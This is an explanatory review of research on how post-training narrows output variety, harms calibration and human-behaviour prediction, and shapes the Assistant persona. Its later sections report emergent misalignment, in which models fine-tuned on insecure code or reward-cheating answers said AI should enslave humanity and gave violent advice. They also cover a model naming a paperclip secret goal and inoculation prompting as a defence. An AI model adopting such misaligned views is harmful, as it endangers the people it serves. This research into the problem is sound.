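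Prompting also leaves much of the lost variety unrecovered. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion weights. They asked the models for stories and measured how much features such as genre, location and the main character's name varied. Asking for several different stories in one conversation increased the variety, but the chat models still fell well short of their base models. Variety increased with model size among the base models but mostly decreased among the chat models.

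### Steering with examples and instructions

A user who knows what kind of variety is missing can describe it or give examples in the prompt. Post-training can make this less effective too. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models adapt to examples that contain information they couldn't otherwise have. In one task, the prompt gave a person's earlier answers to a values survey, and the model had to predict the next answer.

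Across three model families, the chat version was significantly less accurate than the base model in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, where examples mainly show the task, the chat version was better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. Chat models can therefore still use examples, but they have more trouble when the examples contradict what they would predict without them.

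One possible reason, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest but don't test, is that post-training gives a model very strong expectations. Suppose a base model gives two views equal probability, while a chat model gives the first 999 times the probability of the second. If each example is ten times as likely under the second view, one example moves the base model's odds to 10 to 1 in favor of that view. It takes three examples to bring the chat model's odds to about even.

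In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether explicit instructions could still get a fine-tuned model to express the view it was trained against. They fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding one side of a disagreement about values, such as putting individual autonomy above the interests of the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to answer from the opposite side.

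In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the Llama 3.1 versions on that recognition task alone. Both recognition and the ability to follow the instruction rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests the original training had suppressed the ability rather than destroyed it. However, the recognition questions closely resembled the steering instructions, which may explain some of the improvement. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the loss in ordinary chat models is probably smaller.

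### Solutions the model no longer starts

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested whether a model can still complete answers it has stopped giving. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 make 24. A program can list every solution, so they knew which ones were missing from the model's answers.

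Between steps 50 and 275 of reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion weights improved its success rate on the first attempt from 5% to 29%. Over the same period, the share of all solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

Zhou and Li then wrote the first number and operation for the model, such as "4 ×", and let it continue. At step 275, this raised the rate of correct solutions with a chosen opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. They estimated that choosing the remaining steps blindly would succeed about 7% of the time. They also found 28 openings that had led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. Given one of these openings, the later model completed a correct solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier model.

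The model also seemed to have lost the ability to solve some problems at all. At step 275, it couldn't solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. Yet when Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts, it reached a correct solution 18% of the time.

These solutions had become extremely improbable, but the model could still carry them out. The same was often true of longer mathematics problems. When larger models were given a first calculation that only their base models had used, they reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500, a harder set. Fiction has no equally clear test because nobody can list every good story. A solution that never appears in 2,048 attempts is also practically unavailable to a user who can't supply its opening.

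### Putting earlier weights back

If training has made good openings unlikely, an earlier version of the model may still produce them. Zhou and Li compared several ways of using the step-50 version against changes to the prompt and temperature. They gave each method 64 attempts at each of 100 new problems.

| Change to the step-275 model | Success on first attempt | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|
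| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Later layers blended with their step-50 weights | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half of the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the weights of layers 20 to 28 increased variety with no clear loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly, but that could be chance. Splitting the attempts between the two versions found the most solutions but greatly reduced the average accuracy per attempt. That may be acceptable when a program can check every answer, but not when the user sees only one.

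In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) applied a similar method to finished chat models, replacing a block of layers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion weights with the same layers from the base model. To choose the block, they asked the models for random digits and letters within a given range and looked for the block that gave the most even spread of answers while still obeying the instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best block had six layers.

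The hybrid models' poems, stories and jokes were on average 42.5% more varied than the chat models', and a judge model rated their quality 2.1% lower. Averaging all the weights of the base and chat models increased variety by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, the hybrids gave far more of the possible answers, but their precision was 1.8% lower. Their advantage remained at a higher temperature and with verbalized sampling.

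This result is weaker evidence than the Countdown experiment of what survives in a chat model, because the restored layers come from the base model. But it shows that replacing part of the network can undo much of the narrowing while keeping most of what chat training added. The method adds no computation when the model runs, but it requires the base model's weights, which companies with closed models don't publish. The choice of layers also matters, since restoring the last layers instead made Qwen much less accurate.

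### Training that keeps variety

Developers can also try to prevent the loss, most directly by training on several answers to each prompt. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 chat model on program-generated solutions to Countdown problems. When trained on one solution per problem, the model found 47% of all solutions to new problems. When trained on eight, it found 77%. However, collecting several good answers to each ordinary chat prompt is expensive.

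Springer and colleagues propose annotation-anchored training, which separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing a good response:

1. During pretraining, short tags precede each passage and describe its content, such as "TOPIC: family relationships". The model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
2. During SFT, tags describing the response stand between the prompt and the response. The training program masks nearly all of them from the loss, so the model learns to write a response that fits the tags without learning which tags are common in the SFT data.
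3. In use, the model first generates tags and then a response that follows them. The software shows only the response.

The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion weights and fine-tuned each on the same chat data with and without this method. On their entropy measure of variety in stories, the largest base model scored 8.56, its ordinary fine-tuned version 6.88 and its annotation-anchored version 8.30. The method thus prevented about 85% of the loss in the largest model, 56% in the middle one and 73% in the smallest.

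Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest model solved 36.4% of GSM8K problems with the method and 35.4% without it. Stories written with the method also balanced variety and quality better than those from ordinary SFT at any temperature tested, according to the judge model. But these are small models, and some of the added variety reads oddly. One sample story begins with soaring crime and an "alarming decline in the medical field".

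Most of the extra work comes before SFT, when another language model has to tag the pretraining text. Adding the tags only at SFT gave much less benefit, so developers can't easily apply the method to an existing base model. The experiments also stopped at SFT, and later preference training or reinforcement learning could narrow the choice of tags again.

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly, but a model may get that reward by producing bad text. In one experiment from *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), training for diversity made conversations between models look more varied because each run repeated its own nonsense words.

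*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called MoDA that guards against this. During training, the model receives six copies of each prompt, each with a different line in the system message, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each response is rewarded for its quality and, if that quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt, also for its distance from the most similar of the other five responses. MoDA also penalizes excessive length and switching to another language. MARA, described earlier, has a quality threshold too but doesn't reward responses for differing from one another.

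When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B trained with MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model. On four sets of creative and scientific prompts, its average embedding distance was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best model trained with DivPO, a version of DPO that prefers good but unusual responses. MoDA's average score on seven general benchmarks was also 7 points higher than DivPO's and 10.3 points higher than the original model's.

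Some of the gain in embedding distance is expected, because MoDA's reward uses a similar measure. The higher benchmark scores probably come from the quality reward rather than the variety. The role lines do give developers a choice after training: they can leave out the role line to get a single ordinary answer, or generate a separate response for each role to get a varied set.

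## Do a chat model's probabilities still predict facts and people?

A base model's probabilities can serve as forecasts. Researchers can check how often answers are right when the model gives them a probability of 0.7, or how often people accept an offer in a bargaining game when the model gives acceptance that probability. Post-training changes these probabilities to make responses more useful, but it may make the forecasts less accurate. That matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, and to scientists who use language models as stand-ins for human participants.

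### Confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Average confidence | Number of answers | Share correct | Gap |
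|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 500 | 75% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. This model is overconfident at every level, and its ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.5 points, usually written as 0.155.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. The model in the table is right 65.5% of the time. If it reported 65.5% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right,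 0 for wrong), and it is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

### Which objectives reward honest probabilities?

The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining has the same property. Suppose a model can't tell a large group of questions apart. Each question has the same two candidate answers, and the first is right for 60% of the questions. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6.

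A reward of 1 for each correct answer has a different effect. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1. The honest model, with q = 0.6, earns 0.52 on average. A model that always gives the first answer earns 0.60, but its confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 60%.

A KL penalty reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If the reference model gives the first answer a calibrated probability of 0.6, that probability rises at the optimum to 0.80 with β = 0.2 and to 0.99 with β = 0.05.

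DPO applies a cross-entropy loss to people's choices between responses. The loss therefore encourages accurate probabilities about which response a rater would prefer, rather than about whether an answer is true.

OpenAI documented this loss of calibration early, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the model's calibration before and after RLHF. Few developers have published similar comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

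### Why base models are calibrated on whole answers

Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions, where a single token represents the whole answer. In open-ended answers, a model splits the probability of one answer among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right.

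Pretraining never scores the meaning of a whole answer, so it isn't obvious that these shares should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation in three steps:

1. A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss. If its answers at 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce the loss by making every wording of those answers less likely. The researchers prove this step.
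2. Pretraining finds improvements of this kind if they are easy to learn. This is an assumption, with partial support from earlier theory.
3. The improvement is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer before writing it. To make all the wordings of "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust the very first token, so it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris". It doesn't need to know whether "Paris" is right.

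This explanation predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences. It also suggests that reasoning before answering can break calibration, because a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than 1 billion weights. Their calibration didn't depend on accuracy, since a weak model can often be wrong and still give its wrong answers low probabilities. Many chat models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

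A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the training objective causes poor calibration. The base model and a version trained with SFT alone were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly worse.

Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were instead underconfident. Suppose 60% of a model's samples reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If this happens on most questions, the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%, well above the model's confidence.

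To test the third step more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where the add-on succeeded and poor where it failed. It failed mainly when the model reasoned before answering.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports almost the opposite for mathematical reasoning. All the base models it covers were overconfident, with an ECE above 0.3, and RLVR made this worse. Some of the disagreement may come from how confidence was measured. Nakkiran and colleagues scored the most common of 50 answers, which is right more often than a single answer, so their method makes a reasoning model look more cautious. Both results suggest that base models' good calibration doesn't extend to long reasoning.

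### Can further training restore calibration?

If the training objective causes the problem, SFT might repair it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a test with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it further by SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO, using the same data each time. The data covered seven benchmarks and included tasks in which the model judged its own answers.

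SFT restored well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it hardly improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 80.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% before the extra training. DPO gave a similar result.

SFT won't always have this effect. It trains a model to match its training responses, which may be worded confidently even about things the model hasn't learned. The self-judgment tasks in this experiment gave the model direct evidence about its own errors, which ordinary chat data doesn't contain.

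The loss of calibration can be large in finished chat models. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. The base models usually gave low probabilities to their wrong answers, and out of 22,267 questions they gave only 38 to 104 wrong answers with high confidence. The chat models gave probabilities of 0.95 or more to invented answers about obscure subjects.

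Diversity collapse also makes errors harder to detect. A common way to find them is to sample several answers and see whether they disagree. This can't reveal an error when all the samples agree, as the chat model's often did in Liu's test of Qwen3-14B.

### Is the fault in the weights or the chat format?

Most tests of chat models use the chat template, which might itself change the probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the template's effect from that of fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The table shows the ECE of six base models and of their chat versions with and without the template.

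| Model | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The changed weights account for more than four fifths of the average increase, and the template adds the rest. Post-training made the models' probabilities less reliable but their answers more accurate, by 3.7 points without the template and a further 1.1 points with it.

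The chat format also affects the model's stated confidence in an answer. The researchers put the same answer either in the Assistant's turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how sure it was. When the answer appeared as the Assistant's own, average confidence was 16 points higher as measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 points higher when the model wrote a percentage, and 27 points higher when it used a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points.

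These confidence ratings were also inconsistent with one another. Each question had four options and only one could be right, so the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers and 198% to 315% when the answers appeared in the Assistant's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that the model implicitly trusts whatever it has generated. But in the main experiment, the researchers inserted each of the four options into the Assistant's turn, including options the model would not have chosen. A simpler explanation is that the Assistant's answers in post-training data are mostly right, so a model that has learned this pattern would treat an answer's presence in the Assistant's turn as evidence that it is correct. The wording of the prompts may also contribute,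 since some used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Users can get a more realistic estimate by copying a model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. This reduced overconfidence without any training, but didn't eliminate it. For developers who have both the base and chat versions of a model, *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the chat model's confidence.

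### Predicting what people choose

Unlike a factual question, a question about what a person will do may not have a right answer. To predict people well, a model has to give realistic probabilities to mistakes, habits and odd preferences. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* with Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

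Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants see real words such as "seaplane" and invented ones such as "bunkpunk", and press one key if the word exists and another if it doesn't. The model reads the instructions and everything the person has done so far, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the person's next response. A model's score is the average negative log-probability of these responses, the same measure as the pretraining loss, so lower is better.

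In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model outperformed its post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It averaged 0.11 for chat models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By convention, even 0.2 counts as a small effect, so the loss was consistent but small. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

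The difference has grown over time in Qwen, the only model family for which the researchers report several generations. It was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so newer pretraining doesn't explain the increase.

The main results come from prompts without the chat template, and adding the template made the chat models' predictions worse. Giving a model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference, with effects on predictions of individual responses ranging from −0.02 to 0.02.

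### Are chat models merely more deterministic?

Chat models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer responses, which alone would worsen their scores. If 70% of people choose the first of two options, a model that gives it a probability of 0.95 has a higher loss than one that gives it 0.70, although both correctly rank the first option as more popular. Raising the temperature could largely correct the overconfident model's predictions.

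In the experiments where participants chose from a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the chat models' top choices matched participants' responses less often than the base models' did. Sharpening a distribution doesn't change which option ranks first, so post-training had also changed which responses the models ranked highest.

This rules out sharpening as the only cause but doesn't measure its share of the loss. Researchers could estimate that share by finding the best temperature for each chat model and seeing how much of the gap remains.

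### Where chat models predict people better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and chat models on 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. In some games, players bargained over a sum of money or the price of a product. In others, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller's description, or two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. The researchers gave each model the history of the game, read off its probabilities for the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", and calculated how closely these probabilities correlated with what people did.

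The table shows how many times each kind of model had the higher correlation. It also includes two simpler settings: games that people play only once and choices between two lotteries with known odds.

| Setting | Base model better | Chat model better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
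| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Buying from a seller, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Buying from a seller, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the longer games, the base models still won about five times as often as the chat models whether both received plain text or both received the chat template, so the template doesn't explain their advantage.

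These counts are less conclusive than they look. Shapira and colleagues excluded comparisons in which either model gave too little probability to the possible decisions or both predicted people poorly, which left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. Many of the remaining models are also closely related, so their results aren't independent. But the advantage held under other exclusion rules and across model families. The human players faced language models or strategies derived from one, although they didn't know this for certain.

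The chat models' success in the simpler settings is further evidence that they are not merely more deterministic. Those tests compare a model's probability with the share of people who made each choice, so a model that had only become overconfident would have no obvious advantage. Their success also suggests that post-training does not simply make models forget how people behave.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found another setting in which chat models do better. It tested how well 45 models could predict the share of a group that picked each option, using 20 sets of survey questions, moral dilemmas and other choices. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same share. For example, if people split 70 to 30, a prediction of 60 to 40 scores 50 and a prediction of 95 to 5 scores −25.

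The best chat model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. However, Hu and colleagues used the base models' token probabilities but asked the chat models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%", because these matched people much better than the chat models' token probabilities did. A chat model can therefore describe how opinions are divided even when its own probabilities don't reflect that division.

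The benefit of post-training depended on how much people agreed. Across 13 pairs of models, the chat version scored up to 40 points higher on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. This advantage shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at a level equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 between two options. With more disagreement than that, the base models scored higher. A statistical analysis attributed a 6.5-point gain to post-training's direct effect, probably through better instruction-following, and a 1.7-point loss to less varied predictions.

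### What people should do and what they do

Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training moves probability from what people actually say or do towards what they ought to say or do, because raters reward responses that are fair, cooperative and sensible. In a long game, people also bluff, hold grudges and punish opponents who treated them badly, and a model that has learned to avoid such behavior will underestimate how common it is.

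The formula for the optimum shows how the same shift toward higher-reward choices could improve predictions in one setting and worsen them in another. Suppose that after an opponent breaks a promise, 60% of people retaliate and 40% cooperate, and a base model predicts exactly this. If the reward for cooperation is 1 higher than for retaliation and β = 1, training raises the probability of cooperation from 0.40 to 0.64, so the model now predicts the less common choice. Sharpening would instead have made retaliation even more likely.

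Now suppose that 80% of people cooperate in a game they play once, but the base model gives cooperation a probability of 0.60. The same reward raises this to 0.80, which matches the actual rate. Rewarding approved behavior improves predictions when the base model underestimates how often people behave that way.

Shapira and colleagues support their explanation with results from the games that people played only once. For each game, they calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The chat models' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average), and people's choices correlated with it at 0.62.

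This evidence only partly fits the explanation, because raters wouldn't always approve of the equilibrium choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual betrayal. A model that had learned to expect kindness would predict betrayal less often. Simple games of this kind are common in training text, so the chat models may instead have learned to give textbook answers, which Shapira and colleagues also consider possible.

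Base models may also do better in later rounds because they make better use of a player's earlier decisions, which don't exist in the first round. Sorensen and colleagues found that chat models were often worse than base models at using a person's earlier answers to predict the next one. The same weakness could lower chat models' scores on Psych-201, whose transcripts also include each participant's earlier responses. To separate this explanation from the one about norms, researchers could test long games in which most people behave as raters would wish. If chat models still did worse, their use of the history would be the more likely cause.

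Further training can make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on the transcripts in Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, with an effect size of 0.28. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Centaur scored 8.5 and the ordinary chat version of the same base model scored 16.6, both higher than the base model. The chat version improved most on questions where people agreed, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict disagreement.

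## Is a chat model still a predictor of text, now playing one character?

A base model has to predict text by many kinds of writers, and what comes next in a text depends on who is writing. A letter that opens by denying the moon landings will probably go on denying them, so a good predictor continues it that way even if most of its training text treats the landings as fact. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a language model can infer properties of a text's likely writer, such as beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape what it writes next.

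In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus compared models such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The model determines how a text unfolds, and the text can contain characters with goals, but those goals are not the model's. The same model can continue a story in which a thief escapes and one in which the police catch the thief.

Chat models complicate this picture because they generate almost all their text as one character, the Assistant. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that this character was badly underspecified at first, and that models filled it in partly from what people had written about language models.

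Marks and colleagues developed these ideas into the persona selection model in February 2026. Under this account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines the model's simulation of one of them. That character's traits would then largely explain how the chat model behaves. People could sensibly discuss what the character wants, as readers do with a character in a novel, even if such words don't apply to whatever produced the text.

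Some of the evidence that a chat model is playing a character comes from behavior that developers had no obvious reason to reward. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock goal of dangerous AIs in stories. The model could have written "our ancestors" by copying a common phrase, without modeling a character. The paperclip example is better evidence because that goal suits an AI in particular.

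### Fine-tuning as evidence about the speaker

In its strict form, the idea is that fine-tuning acts like conditioning a probability distribution on new evidence. A base model's prediction is then an average over possible speakers:

P(response | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(response | prompt, speaker)

Conditioning changes how probable each speaker is and leaves alone what each speaker would say.

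Suppose a base model allows two kinds of Assistant, a conscientious one with probability 0.95 and a malicious one with probability 0.05. A training example shows the Assistant hiding a security flaw in a program, which the malicious one is ten times as likely to do. Bayes' rule multiplies 0.95 by 1 and 0.05 by 10, which gives 0.95 and 0.50. Dividing by their sum, 1.45, gives new probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.34. A second, independent example of the same strength would change them to about 0.16 and 0.84.

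The update also affects questions unrelated to code. If the conscientious speaker gives a harmful answer to a medical question 0.1% of the time and the malicious one 40% of the time, the model's overall rate rises from 2% to 14% after a single programming example.

Training can only approximate Bayesian updating. Under Bayes' rule, a second copy of the same example adds no evidence, whereas another training pass over the data changes the weights further. The learning rate also affects how much each example counts, so developers partly set the strength of the evidence, as they do with β in the Bayesian reading of the reward objective.

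### How insecure code changes the character

Betley, Warncke and colleagues found an effect of this kind in GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned to write code with security vulnerabilities. The original model rarely wrote such code. According to Nature Asia's summary of their January 2026 article in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others contained violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nature Asia reports that they also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

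On the conditioning account, the spread comes from what the code implies about its author. The same explanation applies to the outdated bird names mentioned earlier. Most people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century, and a model trained on the names also gave 38 as the number of US states.

Critics object that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. An invented example with three speakers shows why this alone doesn't refute the account:

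| Speaker | Probability before | Relative likelihood of the code | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 20 | 0.10 |

The careless speaker gains the most probability, yet the malicious one becomes ten times as likely as before.

A more serious part of the objection is that if the fine-tuned models had stayed well-behaved, supporters could have said the code was only evidence of carelessness. They reply that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, which is unlike ordinary carelessness. That is plausible, but they are explaining a result they already knew. Predicting the result from the model as it was before fine-tuning would be more convincing.

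Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations while it read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. Activations from either the pretrained model or its ordinary chat version could predict how aligned the answers would be after that fine-tuning. What a model already associates with a question therefore seems to affect how far the misalignment reaches.

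The models' activations also give evidence of an existing character. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues looked for features, or recurring patterns of activation, in GPT-4o. One feature became more active in the misaligned versions. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them less common. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

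### The same response to a different prompt

If a training example works as evidence about the speaker, changing the prompt should change what the model learns from it. If the user asked for insecure code, a conscientious programmer and a malicious one would both write it. The example would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, so their probabilities would stay at 0.95 and 0.05.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained the model with a system message that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested it without the message. In one experiment, the training answers to school mathematics problems were in Spanish, in capital letters. A model trained without the system message also answered ordinary requests in Spanish and capitals. When the training data included the message "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered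 such requests in English, though still often in capitals.

In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish training examples included the message about Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that each made the model broadly misaligned: insecure code, responses that cheat to earn a reward, and unusual tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the broad misalignment, and the model still learned the narrow behavior. For insecure code, a similar message that didn't mention the code's flaws did not reduce the misalignment.

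The recorder solos don't fit easily into a simple story about evidence, because odd tastes aren't malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless picks up ill intent from such answers. Perhaps they read like someone trying to annoy the person asking. This result would have been hard to predict with much confidence.

Tan and colleagues attribute inoculation to the training responses becoming less surprising. SFT changes the model most when the training tokens are improbable, so a message that makes the unwanted trait more likely reduces how much the model changes. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts that most strongly elicit a behavior before training protect best against learning it. This fits both explanations, because a response that the prompt calls for is less surprising and less informative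 about the speaker.

A test with invented characters gives some support to the idea that a prompt's effect depends on what the model associates with it. Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen2.5 chat model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. During this fine-tuning, the prompt "You are Bob" protected against learning to answer in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to do so, but "You are Alice" was clearly less effective against learning to write in capitals than an explicit instruction to use them.

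Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. Tan and colleagues found that system messages about the security of the model's code could still bring out broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under various system messages, including harmless ones. If the training message had fully accounted for the insecure code, conditioning would have left the Assistant's character unchanged. Training seems instead to have linked some of the bad behavior to contexts that resemble the training prompts.

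### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

*The Assistant Axis* compares the Assistant with 275 other roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each model five versions of the instructions for each role and asked 240 questions under each version. They averaged the model's activations over its answers in each role to get a vector for that role, then looked for the direction along which these vectors varied most.

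In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. When the researchers ran the same answers through Gemma's base model, the main directions were nearly identical to the chat model's.

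They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations for the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on another identity. When told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own name and that of its developer. With its activations pushed away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

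Two further papers suggest that the materials for the Assistant come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers could detect emotional content in base models' activations as accurately as in chat models'.

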